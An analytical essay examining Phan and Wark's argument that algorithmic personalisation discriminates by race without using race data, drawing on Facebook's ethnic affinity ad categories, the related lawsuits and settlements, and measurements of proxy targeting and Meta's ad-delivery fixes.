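# Thao Phan and Scott Wark on Personalisation and "Racial Discrimination Without 'Race'"

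## The article and the Facebook categories it examines

In *What Personalisation Can Do for You!* (2021), Thao Phan and Scott Wark argue that a company can discriminate by race while holding no data on anyone's race. They examine Facebook, which for several years let advertisers in the United States pick audiences by "ethnic affinity", a label the company inferred from what people did on the site. They contend that when software groups people by similar behaviour, some of the groups can function as racial categories, even after the company has deleted the categories themselves.

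The article appeared in the journal *Culture Machine*, in a volume on machine intelligences. Phan had earlier written about whiteness and Amazon's Echo speaker. Wark did the research as part of "People Like You", a project on personalisation that the Wellcome Trust funded from 2018 to 2022. Their subtitle, "How to Do Racial Discrimination Without 'Race'", plays on an essay by the media scholar Wendy H. K. Chun. They also take their approach from Chun, asking what Facebook's categories did with race and mostly leaving aside what race is.

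The article is a conceptual case study based on press releases, marketing pages, film trailers, news reports and other scholars' research. Phan and Wark had no access to Facebook's systems, which they write are not black boxes that researchers can prise open, and they measured nothing themselves. They examined the labels those systems produced and how the company talked about them. This is enough to support claims about what the categories were for, but finding out how many people missed an advertisement for a job or a flat because of them would require different evidence.

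### How behaviour becomes an audience

Facebook makes its money from advertisers, and it can charge them because it knows a lot about its users. It records when someone likes a page, joins a group, clicks on an advertisement or switches the site into Spanish. Software compares that record with other people's and attaches labels to it, such as an interest in yoga or a likelihood of moving house. The non-profit newsroom ProPublica found nearly 50,000 of these labels, as it reported in *Facebook Lets Advertisers Exclude Users by Race* in October 2016. An advertiser picks labels from a menu to include or exclude people, and pays Facebook to show the advertisement to whoever remains. As Phan and Wark point out, Facebook is selling access to an audience. The advertiser does not receive a list of names.

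The general name for this is *personalisation*. In its loosest sense, it means fitting a product to a particular person, such as by putting a monogram on a shirt. On a platform, it means choosing the content, advertisements or services a person sees using data about that person and about other people whom the system judges similar. The data about other people is essential because Facebook often has too little data about one user to guess well, so it fills the gaps with the behaviour of similar users. If people who follow the same pages as you clicked on a film trailer, you may well see the trailer too. Phan and Wark base their larger claim, that personalisation is discriminatory by its nature, on this use of similar users.

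Who sees an advertisement depends on both *targeting*, the advertiser's choice of who may see it, and *delivery*, the platform's choice of who among them does. If an employer targets every adult in Ohio but cannot afford to reach them all, Facebook chooses which of them see the advertisement. The Markup's *Does Facebook Still Sell Discriminatory Ads* (2020) explains that Facebook's algorithm predicts who will be interested, using people's activity on the site and details such as age and gender. The audience could therefore be lopsided even if the employer did not want to exclude anyone. The ethnic affinity categories were a targeting tool, and for years the public argument was almost entirely about targeting.

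Three other terms recur in the article. A *proxy* is a piece of data that correlates with another, such as race, and can stand in for it, as a postcode often can in a segregated city. *Racialisation* is the process by which people come to be sorted and treated as members of a race. Phan and Wark don't formally define the word, but the emphasis on process matters to their argument that software can take part in it. *Post-racial* describes the belief that, in their words, "race is no longer a determining social factor". They don't hold this belief but find it implied in the marketing of personalisation, which suggests that a system with data on your interest in yoga and cake no longer needs a crude label like "Asian".

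### Three categories and Facebook's defence of them

Facebook's three ethnic affinity categories were African American, US Hispanic and Asian American. The Christian Science Monitor's *Is Facebook engaging in racial profiling for advertisers?*, from March 2016, gives examples of how users were assigned to them. Liking the television channel BET or the magazine *Essence*, or joining the African American Chamber of Commerce group, could put a user in the African American category. Setting the site's language to Spanish was a signal for the US Hispanic category. Everyone else fell into a group called "non-multicultural". Facebook offered no option to exclude white people, as the Washington State Attorney General's Office later noted, but an advertiser who excluded all three categories would reach a largely white audience.

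Facebook responded to the charge of racial profiling by saying that its categories recorded what people liked, not their race. The site had no field for users to state their race. A spokesperson told the technology site Ars Technica that a member of the African American group might "like African-American content", but that the company did not tell advertisers this person was black. A since-deleted tutorial for marketers, which Phan and Wark quote from screenshots in the press, described the product as "based on affinity, not ethnicity". In an undated statement, Facebook called reports of targeting by race "not accurate" and listed languages, likes and group membership among the signals it used.

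Taken literally, the defence holds up. The categories did not record race, and they sometimes missed it. Julia Angwin, who led much of ProPublica's reporting, recalls in The Markup's *Facebook Quietly Ends Racial Ad Profiling* (2020) that two colleagues, Surya Mattu and Terry Parris Jr., both discovered that Facebook had given them an African American affinity. Neither is Black. (Two people tell us nothing about the overall error rate, of course.)

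But a proxy does not have to be perfect to work, which weakens the defence. When ProPublica asked why ethnic affinity sat under "Demographics" in the advertising menu if it was not a demographic trait, Facebook replied that it planned to move it. The journalist Danny Sullivan, who was sympathetic to Facebook, asked in MarTech's *Facebook's racial targeting isn't new, bad or always illegal despite renewed attention* whether ethnic affinity was just a proxy for race and answered, "By and large, yes." He thought this was often harmless or useful, and gave the example of a company whose razors suit Black men, who suffer more from razor bumps. Facebook's own example was a brand that excludes the Hispanic group from an English-language campaign to compare it with the same campaign in Spanish.

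There is also a tension in Facebook's case. Its chief privacy officer, Erin Egan, wrote in *Improving Enforcement and Promoting Diversity* (2016) that the company would keep exploring how the categories could promote the inclusion of underrepresented communities. The categories could do that only if a good share of the people in them belonged to those communities. If a category is accurate enough for advertisers to include Black users, they can also use it to exclude them.

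### When the categories began

Phan and Wark write that Facebook offered the categories "between 2016 and 2020", but the first date is wrong. The Christian Science Monitor reported in March 2016 that the feature had been available to advertisers since November 2014. Facebook told MarTech that the Hispanic category had started that month and the other two in 2015, and Facebook marketing slides cite figures on all three groups from October 2015. One of the article's main examples also suggests an earlier start, since it is Facebook's campaign for the 2015 film *Straight Outta Compton*.

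The categories drew public attention in March 2016, when a panel at the South by Southwest festival described how Universal had used them to show different trailers for that film to Black and non-Black audiences. The dating error does not damage the argument. If anything, the correct date means the categories ran for well over a year with little scrutiny.

Phan and Wark say Facebook renamed "ethnic affinity" to "multicultural affinity" in early 2017, but the press was already using both names in March 2016. The label in the advertising menu changed later.

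### ProPublica's tests and Facebook's first restrictions

In October 2016 ProPublica bought an advertisement aimed at house hunters and excluded anyone with an African American, Asian American or Hispanic affinity. Facebook approved it in 15 minutes. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 forbids housing advertisements that indicate a preference based on race, and a civil rights lawyer who saw the options called them "massively illegal".

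ProPublica clarified that the test advertisement ran in Facebook's housing categories but was not for a home. Sullivan reported that it promoted a forum for renters, and added that one advertisement excluding a group proves little if the same advertiser reaches that group with another version. The test therefore showed that the menu offered the exclusion and that nobody at Facebook stopped it, but not that a landlord had turned anyone away.

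In November 2016 Egan announced that Facebook would disable the categories for advertisements it identified as offering housing, employment or credit, the areas where civil rights groups had raised concerns. Facebook published the details in February 2017 in *Improving Enforcement and Promoting Diversity* (2017). It would use machine learning to help identify such advertisements and would reject any that included or excluded people by multicultural affinity. Advertisers in those fields who used any other audience label would have to certify that they were obeying the law.

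ProPublica tested Facebook again in November 2017, this time with advertisements for fictional rental apartments, which answered the first objection to the earlier test. Its reporters bought dozens of advertisements and asked Facebook to hide them from African Americans, Jews, Spanish speakers, people interested in wheelchair ramps and other groups. ProPublica reported that Facebook approved every one. Facebook took less than a minute to approve an advertisement that excluded African Americans, Asian Americans and Spanish-speaking Hispanic people. The slowest approval, for an advertisement that excluded people interested in Islam, took 22 minutes. The reporters never saw a certification screen. Ami Vora, a Facebook vice president, called the approvals "a failure in our enforcement" and blamed a technical fault.

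By then the category was labelled "Multicultural Affinity" and listed under "Behaviors". The reporters also got the same result without using it, by targeting only Brooklyn ZIP codes where more than half the residents were non-Hispanic white people. Facebook approved that advertisement as well.

According to Facebook's *Removed Exclusion Targeting of Multicultural Affinity Segments for Ads* (2017), the company stopped letting advertisers exclude people by these categories on 1 December 2017. Advertisers could still use them to include people. When fair housing groups sued in March 2018, ProPublica (2018) found that Facebook was blocking exclusion by race in housing advertisements, but that advertisers could still exclude people interested in Telemundo, the Spanish-language television network.

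### Agreements, settlements and a federal charge

Washington State had been investigating Facebook since the first ProPublica story. Its investigators placed 20 fake advertisements for things like apartments, jobs, loans and restaurants that excluded ethnic minorities from the audience, and Facebook approved all 20. In July 2018 the company signed a binding agreement with the Washington State Attorney General's Office. It promised to remove, within 90 days, the tools that let advertisers exclude people by race, national origin, religion, sexual orientation, disability and several other traits from seeing advertisements for housing, employment, credit, insurance and businesses open to the public. It also paid $90,000 in costs and fees.

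The agreement covered many kinds of business. It applied only to labels that explicitly described a protected trait, as ProPublica's *Facebook Promises to Bar Advertisers From Targeting Ads by Race or Ethnicity* explained. An advertiser could no longer exclude "Chinese people" but could exclude people interested in "Chinese literature". Facebook denied having broken the law and cited Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields internet companies from liability for what others post.

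A month later the company removed some 5,000 more targeting options and named four of them: "Native American culture", "Passover", "Evangelicalism" and "Buddhism". Phan and Wark describe the removal as a response to a lawsuit, but the ProPublica report they cite is headlined *Facebook Says New Ad Limits Aren't Response to Lawsuits*. The Justice Department had joined the fair housing suit four days earlier, which suggests they may be right but doesn't prove it. According to the same report, some of the removed options had good uses. The Michael J. Fox Foundation, for example, had used "Passover" to find people of Ashkenazi Jewish ancestry for Parkinson's research.

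On 19 March 2019 Facebook settled with civil rights organisations in five agreements worth nearly $5 million, according to Axios' *ACLU reaches settlement with Facebook over discriminatory ads* (2019). Advertisers of housing, jobs and credit could no longer target by age, gender or ZIP code. ProPublica reported that they would have to use a separate portal and could not target any area with a radius of less than 15 miles. The multicultural affinity categories remained available for all other advertising.

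Nine days later the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) charged Facebook with violating the Fair Housing Act. Part of the charge concerned familiar practices, such as letting advertisers exclude people interested in Hispanic culture or draw a red line around neighbourhoods on a map. The rest concerned how Facebook delivered advertisements. HUD (2019) alleged that Facebook groups users who have similar attributes and behaviour, presumes that they share an interest or lack of interest in a housing advertisement, and so may recreate groups defined by race or another protected trait, whatever the advertiser wanted. No court had yet tested this allegation, and a federal settlement followed only in 2022. Still, the allegation is very close to what Phan and Wark would argue two years after the charge, although HUD was not engaged in cultural theory.

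### The end of the categories

In May 2020 Tenderness Health Care, a Wisconsin care agency, advertised for personal care workers on Facebook. It asked Facebook to show the advertisement only to people with an African American affinity and to nobody over 54. Facebook's rules already forbade using the affinity categories in job advertisements, but Facebook took this one down only after The Markup asked about it. Unlike the advertisements ProPublica bought, it came from a real employer. It also used the category to include Black people, presumably to recruit them. The law on job advertisements covers such targeting as well as exclusion by white employers.

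On 11 August 2020, about a week after The Markup's enquiry, Facebook announced on its business pages that it was removing the categories altogether, though it still directed advertisers to options based on language and culture. It described the change as a tidying-up of options that advertisers seldom used or that duplicated others. This is hard to reconcile with The Markup's finding that civil and voting rights groups, Black-focused health groups, politicians of both parties and commercial advertisers had all been using them. Facebook faced other pressures that summer. *How Facebook's Advertising Algorithms Can Discriminate By Race and Ethnicity* notes that the removal came just after a July boycott in which more than a thousand large companies stopped advertising on the site, and that Kian Lavi, who worked at Facebook, wrote on Twitter of having spent three years pushing the company to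 drop the category. Phan and Wark saw the announcement as a belated acceptance of the inevitable.

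## Why Phan and Wark say personalisation discriminates

Facebook deleted its three affinity categories in August 2020 but kept the technique that had produced them. Phan and Wark's main argument is against that technique. They write that personalised services are discriminatory "by their very nature", and they regard deliberate abuse by advertisers as a distraction from this larger problem.

### The paradox of personalisation

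A platform has to compare you with other people before it can treat you as an individual. Wark (2022) explains this paradox of personalisation in *Personalisation in the Expanded Field*, using the example of an advertisement in his feed. The system targets the advertisement at a category it has put him in, rather than tailoring it to him.

Phan and Wark draw on *Algorithmic personalisation as a mode of individuation*, in which two British social scientists, Lury and Day, argue that personalisation "always involves generalisation". Their main example is collaborative filtering, a technique behind many recommendation systems. A music service, for example, might have a grid with users along one side and songs along the other. Each cell is for one user's rating of one song, but most are empty because most people have rated very few songs. To guess the missing ratings, the algorithm uses the existing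 ones to place every user on a kind of map. It treats users who are close together as alike and recommends to each what their neighbours enjoyed. As real ratings come in, they replace the guesses and change which users are close together.

That grid doesn't record anyone's age, sex or race, and Lury and Day stress that the method doesn't need this information. This gives some technical support to the marketing promise that a platform can do without crude labels. But it also means that when a platform recommends something "for you", its picture of you is partly based on strangers' behaviour.

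Phan and Wark draw on two other scholars. Robert Prey, who studied music streaming, writes that platforms contain no individuals, "only ways of seeing people as individuals". Kris Cohen describes a "personhood of preference", in which a platform treats whatever you do as a preference for one thing over another. If you join a group to argue with its members, for example, the platform may treat you as a fan. Hesmondhalgh (2025), in *Subjectivity, culture and the datafication of music*, criticises the theory of selfhood behind Prey's work, but this matters little to the argument about discrimination, which depends only on the claim about how the software sorts people.

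### The argument step by step

Phan and Wark write as media theorists and don't number their premises. Put in order, their argument runs roughly like this:

1. To personalise a service, a platform has to group people by likeness.
2. Grouping people means discriminating among them, in the sense of telling them apart and giving some features more weight than others.
3. In a racially unequal society, behaviour often follows race, so a group of people who behave alike may also be largely of one race.
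4. Personalisation can therefore include or exclude people by race without naming it.
5. Racial discrimination is what personalisation is "designed to do".

The first premise is true of Facebook's advertising, the case that matters most to the article, because that advertising relies on comparing users. But it isn't true of all personalisation. Lury and Day contrast collaborative filtering with content-based filtering, which recommends things similar to what a user already likes. The internet radio service Pandora works this way, choosing songs using a list of 450 musical properties. In principle, such a system could serve a single listener without comparing them with anyone else.

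For the second premise, Phan and Wark draw on the political geographer Louise Amoore, who writes in *Cloud Ethics* (2020) that an algorithm "must necessarily discriminate to have any traction in the world". It has to give some features of its input more weight than others. A spam filter that gave every word the same weight, for example, couldn't tell spam from other mail. Amoore also doubts that engineers can fix a biased system by removing the biased part. *Louise Amoore, 'Cloud Ethics'*, a review in Theory, Culture & Society, explains that this hope assumes an algorithm is a series of steps, one of which has gone wrong. In machine learning, the result comes from relations among many functions, so there may be no single faulty step to remove.

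Amoore's claim is hard to deny, but it is a weak criticism of algorithms. Coyne (2021), in *Algorithms and ethics*, says the same of any technology and gives the example of a doorway, whose width and opener let some people through and keep others out. Every door discriminates in this sense, but a narrow one becomes objectionable when someone in a wheelchair needs to get into the building.

The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which is a factual claim. Lury and Day were cautious about it, writing in a note that it "remains to be seen" whether the new groupings will coincide with older demographic divisions, transform them or replace them. Wark goes further than the premise, arguing that a system can produce unequal outcomes even from "otherwise-neutral data". He gives no example of neutral data in the post, and the argument is easier to defend without this claim. If people's likes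 had no connection with race, it is hard to see how grouping people by their likes would sort them by race.

The fourth premise is only that personalisation *can* sort people by race. It follows easily from the first and third, and the ethnic affinity categories are enough to show it.

### From telling people apart to treating them worse

The fifth step is much harder to reach. Phan and Wark openly use "discriminate" to mean both discernment, or telling things apart, and segregation, which imposes a distinction on people by fiat. The filmmaker and theorist Trinh T. Minh-ha calls segregation "the apartheid type of difference". Two sentences after introducing both senses, Phan and Wark conclude that personalisation is designed to discriminate racially.

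The first two premises show that personalisation discriminates in the sense of discernment, which a wine taster does without wronging anybody. The conclusion is an accusation only if it uses the second sense, and the first four steps don't include the claim that the people the software separates end up worse off.

Phan and Wark call personalised services "discriminatory" in the article, but in the conference abstract they write, "These services are discriminate." The adjective "discriminate" means making careful distinctions. It may be a slip, but their first two premises support "discriminate" rather than "discriminatory".

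Philosophers have tried to say what has to be added. On the account that Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen defends in *Born Free and Equal?* (2014), discriminating against people means treating them worse than others because they belong, or seem to belong, to a socially salient group. A group is salient if membership matters across many areas of life, as it does with race and sex. When such treatment is wrong, he argues, the harm it does to people makes it wrong. The third premise goes some way towards showing that a salient group is involved, but the argument still needs a premise about harm: the people whom personalisation leaves out along racial lines lose something that matters. (Not everyone agrees that the wrong lies in harm. Deborah Hellman, for one, thinks it lies in demeaning people. Her account would require a different extra premise, but it would still require one.)

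The word "designed" is also a difficulty, because Phan and Wark themselves say that Facebook built its affinity groups to generate clicks and sales, an aim they call morally neutral or even "morally-vacuous". Such a system could end up sorting people by race without anyone designing it to. They say that bias is especially hard to remove if developers keep tuning a system towards race-based outcomes because those outcomes suit their purposes. Evidence of such tuning would justify the word, but the article has none from inside Facebook.

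The claim is much stronger if it is only about the ethnic affinity categories. Danny Sullivan, who defended them in MarTech, conceded that although the option technically did not use anyone's race, targeting by race was ultimately "what it's designed to do". But he was describing three labels, and Phan and Wark apply almost the same words to personalisation as a whole. They generalise in a similar way just before their conclusion, where they cite a news report from The Markup. It reported that some critics, in light of the federal housing case, thought Facebook discriminated "all on its own" when delivering advertisements. Phan and Wark take this to imply that Facebook's methods are inherently discriminatory for "all of its ads". The Markup also noted that federal law prohibits discrimination in particular fields, namely housing, employment and financial services, where being left out can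 seriously harm people.

Phan and Wark call discrimination a function "inherent to algorithmic culture", so on a more charitable reading, "designed" may refer to what the system does when it works properly, whatever its makers wanted. If the system groups people who behave alike, and behaviour correlates with race, then it will sort people by race even if nothing malfunctions and no advertiser is bigoted. I think this is the best version of the argument, and it explains why deleting a label would change so little. It establishes that racial sorting is a normal result of personalisation, but whether the sorting wrongs anyone still depends on what the platform is distributing. In his later post, Wark says only that personalisation "might" produce discriminatory outcomes.

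### Three test cases

Suppose a landlord advertises a flat and excludes everyone with an African American affinity, much as ProPublica's reporters did in their test. All the premises hold in this case, including the missing one. People who never see the advertisement are less likely to apply for the flat, and they miss it because Facebook has put them in a group that stands in for a race. This would be discrimination in both senses even if the landlord did not dislike Black tenants and merely thought the exclusion would save money.

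However, the harm depends on what the excluded group sees instead. If the landlord shows them another advertisement for the same flat, as Sullivan suggested an advertiser might, the software has still sorted people by race, but nobody has lost the chance to rent.

The software also distinguishes between people when an advertiser picks an audience for its interest in yoga, one of the fine-grained labels that Phan and Wark found in Facebook's marketing material. If interest in yoga follows race in the United States, this audience will be racially lopsided too, though the article gives no figures on this. When the advertisement is for yoga mats, the people left out lose almost nothing. Calling this racial segregation would stretch the term so far that it would also apply to a poster in a yoga studio. But if a landlord advertises a flat to the same audience, the example begins to resemble the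 first case, even though the label and the software haven't changed.

Phan and Wark could answer that small exclusions add up. They say that affinity groups normalise discrimination "at scale", and a person who misses thousands of advertisements because of how Facebook has grouped them might lose a good deal overall, even if no single advertisement mattered. That is plausible, but somebody would have to measure the accumulated losses. One way to start is to look at each field separately, which can show what people stand to lose. Open Rights Group's *Profiling by Proxy* (2025), which argues that the profiling behind Meta's advertisements fuels discrimination, has separate sections on employment, gambling, credit, health, housing and education.

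In the third case, Facebook gives a White user an African American affinity, and the landlord's exclusion applies to that user too. This could well have happened. According to *How Facebook's Advertising Algorithms Can Discriminate By Race and Ethnicity*, the "African-American Culture" option that Facebook offered in 2021 contained 75% fewer White users than the old category, so the old one must have included a fair number. Facebook could point to such a user as proof that affinity is not ethnicity, on the grounds that an exclusion that also shuts out White people can't be racial.

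In *Affinity Profiling and Discrimination by Association in Online Behavioural Advertising*, the legal scholar Sandra Wachter (2019) proposes applying the concept of *discrimination by association*, which covers people who are treated significantly worse than others because of a relationship or association with a protected group. An assumed affinity can count as an association, and the person doesn't have to belong to the group. A White user whom Facebook had misclassified could therefore bring a claim, and a Black user could bring one without having to prove or disclose their race. As the Oxford Internet Institute's *Public at risk of discrimination from online behavioural advertising* points out, people can miss out on products and services whether or not a profile describes them accurately.

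This makes Facebook's distinction between liking a culture and belonging to it much weaker. It goes a little further than Lippert-Rasmussen's definition, which covers people who seem to belong to a group. Facebook could say that it never took the White user to be Black, only to be interested in Black culture, but association would cover that too. However, Wachter's proposal was about European Union law, and Facebook offered these categories only in the United States. Her definition also requires the treatment to be "significantly worse", a requirement missing from Phan and Wark's argument. One of her examples is not being shown an advertisement, which is easy to accept as significantly worse treatment if the advertisement is for a flat, but hard to accept if it is for a yoga mat.

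### The case for multicultural marketing

Some advertisers sort people by race or culture to offer them something. *Driving Relevance and Inclusion with Multicultural Marketing*, by Christian Martinez, then Facebook's head of multicultural, is the company's fullest defence of the practice. Martinez wrote that most advertising he saw in traditional media was for people who didn't look like him or speak Spanish, and he called the experience "incredibly marginalizing". With affinity targeting, a non-profit could invite Hispanic people to a career fair, and a merchant could find Black women who might want hair products made for them. The merchant might also exclude other groups, which the industry calls "exclusion targeting". Martinez distinguished this from "negative exclusion", such as refusing Black tenants at an apartment building. In a statement printed by Fortune (2016), Facebook said multicultural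 advertising should be "a tool for empowerment".

Facebook was earning money from these advertisements, so its enthusiasm for them proves little, but some of its critics agreed with part of its defence. Aaron Rieke of Upturn, which was pressing Facebook to do more against discrimination, accepted that targeting related to race could be "useful and inclusive" when the right people used it. In *Facebook, race, and ads*, Rieke mentions health officials, community organisers, political groups and sellers of specialised products. It would be odd to say that a health department wrongs White people by advertising sickle-cell screening mainly to Black people.

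Phan and Wark also quote Antonio García Martínez, who once ran Facebook's ad targeting, on reaching "underserved" minority markets. They present the phrase as a justification for the ethnic affinity categories, but in *Are Facebook Ads Discriminatory?* García Martínez was considering what would happen if Facebook stopped both targeting and its own selection of likely customers for housing and job advertisements. He thought this would hurt legitimate businesses, such as a bank's mortgage arm for Hispanic customers. This objection is more awkward for Phan and Wark than the one about hair products, because never hearing about a suitable mortgage does a Hispanic family real harm.

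García Martínez still thought that a company advertising senior executive jobs in *Esquire* but not in *Marie Claire* would violate the spirit of the law, and that the government should act against it as it does against Facebook.

In their conference abstract, Phan and Wark concede that proxies "can and do" help marketers reach underserved groups, but add that the same proxies necessarily allow platforms to exclude people by protected characteristics. Both claims are true, but they support the fourth step of the argument better than the fifth. In the article, Phan and Wark reply that the corporate language of inclusion rarely leads to material change and helps Facebook avoid responsibility for racial categorisation. That is a fair criticism of Facebook's public relations, but it doesn't apply to Rieke's health officials.

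The defence has a practical weakness. It depends on separating benign exclusion from the negative kind, but Martinez admitted that Facebook often couldn't know the details of a rental or a job application. He wrote that the company would act if it learned of discrimination, or if the responsible government agency told it that an advertisement was illegal. But the people the advertiser has excluded, who are best placed to complain, never see the advertisement.

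## Why leaving race out of the data does not settle the matter

Facebook collected no data on race and deleted the categories that resembled races. Both are ways of making a system *race-blind*. Phan and Wark object that other data can take the place of data on race. They don't test any method for making an algorithm fair or propose a remedy.

### Proxies that are useful for honest reasons

Phan and Wark take their definition of a proxy from the computer scientist Anupam Datta and colleagues. They think proxies are hard to remove, and they quote Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, who point out that a variable can be "genuinely relevant" to a sensible decision and still lead to worse results for a protected group.

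Suppose a mortgage lender advertises to people who follow pages about buying a home. Following those pages is good evidence that someone wants a mortgage. If White users follow them more often, perhaps because more of their friends own homes, the audience will be disproportionately White. The lender can't remove the racial information without losing some of the information about who wants a mortgage. Barocas and Selbst add that data mining can mask deliberate discrimination. A lender who wanted to avoid Black customers could choose the same pages and claim to be looking only for people who want a mortgage.

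Phan and Wark cite a Facebook example from a 2018 study by Till Speicher and colleagues. Of the users whom Facebook listed as interested in *Nuestro Diario*, a Guatemalan newspaper, 98% also had Facebook's Hispanic affinity label, so an advertiser who could not use the label could target people interested in the newspaper instead. But both the interest and the label were Facebook's guesses, and nobody in the comparison had stated their race or ethnicity. The newspaper is a good proxy for including Hispanic users, because almost everyone interested in it had the label. It would be much less useful for excluding them, because most Hispanic people in the United States presumably don't follow a Guatemalan newspaper.

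Advertisers kept using proxies after August 2020. For The Markup's *Facebook Got Rid of Racial Ad Categories. Or Did It?*, reporters searched the news feeds of a paid panel of Facebook users from March to July 2021. One advertisement for the discount chain Family Dollar combined an interest in coupons with interests in Black History Month, the NAACP and several Black fraternities and sororities. California's health department also used such interests. The search found no advertisement that appeared to break civil rights law, so it is evidence that the proxies were available and popular, but not that anyone used them to exclude people from homes or jobs.

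### What the deletion changed

Jinyan Zang tested how well these options tracked race in *How Facebook's Advertising Algorithms Can Discriminate By Race and Ethnicity* by comparing them with people's own statements about their race. The statements came from North Carolina's public list of about 8 million voters, who can give their race and ethnicity when they register. Zang uploaded lists of voters from one group at a time and noted how many of them Facebook estimated an advertisement could reach in a day, first without a targeting option and then with one. In January 2021, for example, adding "African-American Culture" lowered the estimate for Black voters from 379,000 to 142,000, so the option covered 37% of them.

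Zang measured the affinity categories in January 2020, seven months before Facebook removed them, and the similar "culture" options that remained in January 2021.

| Option | Share of the named group covered | Share of other voters covered |
|---|---|---|
| African American (US), 2020 | 43% of Black voters | 39% of White voters |
| African-American Culture, 2021 | 37% of Black voters | 8% of White voters |
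| Hispanic (US – All), 2020 | 27.3% of Hispanic voters | 0.5% of non-Hispanic voters |
| Hispanic American Culture, 2021 | 9.8% of Hispanic voters | 1.1% of non-Hispanic voters |
| Asian American (US), 2020 | 8.9% of Asian voters | 0.1% of White voters |
| Asian American Culture, 2021 | 7.4% of Asian voters | 1.4% of White voters |

By 2020 the African American category hardly distinguished Black voters from White ones. Because North Carolina has many more White voters than Black ones, the category contained about 428,000 White voters there and only 150,000 Black voters. Nationally it included about 87 million users, roughly two and a half times the number of Black adults.

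Suppose a landlord could exclude either group from an advertisement, which Facebook's rules for housing advertisements forbade in both years. After excluding the old African American category, the landlord could still reach 57% of Black voters and 61% of White voters, a small difference. Excluding "African-American Culture" would leave 63% of Black voters and 92% of White voters. The landlord would reach more people of both races, but a Black voter would be about a third less likely than a White voter to remain in the audience. The option Facebook kept would therefore have been much more effective for someone who wanted to discriminate.

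The Hispanic and Asian options changed in the opposite direction. In 2020, a Hispanic voter was more than 50 times as likely as a non-Hispanic voter to be in the Hispanic category, but only about nine times as likely to be in its 2021 counterpart. "Asian American Culture" included roughly 1,400 Asian voters, along with 9,400 Black and 18,000 White voters.

These results partly support and partly undercut two of Phan and Wark's claims. They write that the affinity categories did "almost identical work" to race. That is hard to maintain for the African American category as it stood in 2020, at least in North Carolina. It is more plausible for the Hispanic category, which missed most Hispanic voters but included few others. They also write that deleting the categories "does nothing to tackle" discrimination by proxy. This was, if anything, too mild for Black users, since a more accurate proxy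 remained available, but too strong for Hispanic and Asian users, because the most obvious substitutes were less accurate than the deleted categories.

Zang compared one option in 2020 with a different one in 2021, and did not measure the culture options in 2020. "African-American Culture" may already have been the more precise option when both were available, so the figures don't show that deleting the other option improved it.

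### A tool that ignored age, gender and ZIP code

Advertisers can also target people without choosing any interests. To create a *Lookalike Audience*, an advertiser uploads a list of customers and Facebook finds the users most similar to them, producing an audience of 1% to 10% of its users in a country. Under its 2019 settlement with civil rights groups, Facebook built a second version for housing, job and credit advertisements, the *Special Ad Audience*, which ignored age, gender and ZIP code when judging similarity. This made it a good test of what computer scientists call *fairness through unawareness*, the idea that a system can't discriminate by a trait if its data leaves out that trait and its close proxies.

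Zang gave both tools lists of 10,000 voters of a single race and asked for the most similar 1% of users in the United States. To estimate the racial makeup of the resulting audience, Zang measured its overlap with a million other Black voters and a million White voters. If the tool had used no information connected with race, each group should have made up about 50% of the overlap.

Special Ad Audiences were designed to prevent discrimination. In 2021, a list of Black voters produced a Special Ad Audience whose overlap was 76% Black, compared with 89% for the ordinary Lookalike Audience, so the restrictions may have helped a little. But when the list was of White voters, the Special Ad Audience was more skewed than the Lookalike Audience, with an overlap that was 81% White compared with 71%.

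Removing ZIP codes did not remove their influence either. When Zang used only White voters from ZIP codes that were more than 90% White, the White share of the audience rose from 81% to 91%, even though the tool did not take into account where people lived. Zang recounts that Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues found much the same with gender in 2019, when a list of women produced a Special Ad Audience that was 91.2% women.

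Zang could not inspect the system to find out why this happened, but there are plausible explanations. Racial groups tend to visit different websites and use different devices. Facebook also has data on people's friends, and in research that Zang cites, White Americans' social networks were on average 91% White and Black Americans' were 83% Black. Because so much of this information overlaps, a system can produce nearly the same results even after several variables are removed.

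Unawareness did not fail in every test. In 2021, Special Ad Audiences built from lists of Asian voters were between 36% and 44% Asian, against a baseline of 33%, while one Lookalike Audience reached 100%. The tests also used lists of people of only one race. Few businesses have customer lists like that, so Zang's figures show what the tool could do rather than what it usually did. The results are most worrying when an employer whose staff are nearly all White asks Facebook to find more people like them.

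### Using race to even out delivery

Lookalike tools help an advertiser choose an audience, but Facebook's own delivery system can skew who sees an advertisement even when the chosen audience is balanced. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes how earlier researchers established this by running paired advertisements with the same targeting, so that any difference in who saw them came from the platform. Facebook's parent company, Meta (2023), acknowledged that people's interests and activity could affect how advertisements reached different demographic groups even without targeting by age, gender or ZIP code.

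In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta over housing advertisements and settled the case at the same time. Meta denied wrongdoing and paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the most the law allowed, according to Reuters (2022). More importantly, the settlement required Meta to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing and to build a new system to reduce racial and other disparities in ad delivery, according to the Justice Department's case summary, *United States v. Meta Platforms*. Meta began using this Variance Reduction System for US housing advertisements in January 2023 and planned to extend it to jobs and credit, according to its *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023).

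Unlike the earlier fixes, the system needs information about race. Meta doesn't ask users for their race, so it estimates it from their surname and ZIP code. Facebook had removed ZIP code from its tools because it can stand in for race, and the system now uses it for the same reason.

Meta first works out a baseline. It takes everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and calculates what share of all the advertisements they saw in the past 30 days went to each racial group. It then compares these shares with the shares for the advertisement in question:

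variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |baseline share − actual share|

Suppose the baseline audience for a flat advertisement is 20% Black, 15% Hispanic, 55% White and 10% other, but Meta has been showing it to an audience that is 10% Black, 15% Hispanic, 65% White and 10% other. The differences are 10, 0, 10 and 0 points, and half their sum is 10%. Meta would have to move 10% of the showings from White users to Black users to match the baseline.

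It does this through the auction that decides which advertisement a user sees. Meta multiplies the advertiser's bid by its estimate of how likely the user is to click or take another action the advertiser wants, then adds a score for quality. The new system raises or lowers the bid to bring the audience closer to the baseline. The part of the software that makes this adjustment receives a numerical summary of the user and the latest variance, but not the user's race. Meta does use information about race to measure the skew, which a fully race-blind company could not do.

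### What the outside checks found

The settlement set targets for housing advertisements. For example, 81% of those shown at least 1,000 times had to have a racial variance of 10% or less. The consulting firm Guidehouse checked Meta's compliance and had issued five reports by the end of 2024. But it worked from totals that Meta supplied and ran no advertisements of its own, so it was much better able to check Meta's arithmetic than the underlying counts.

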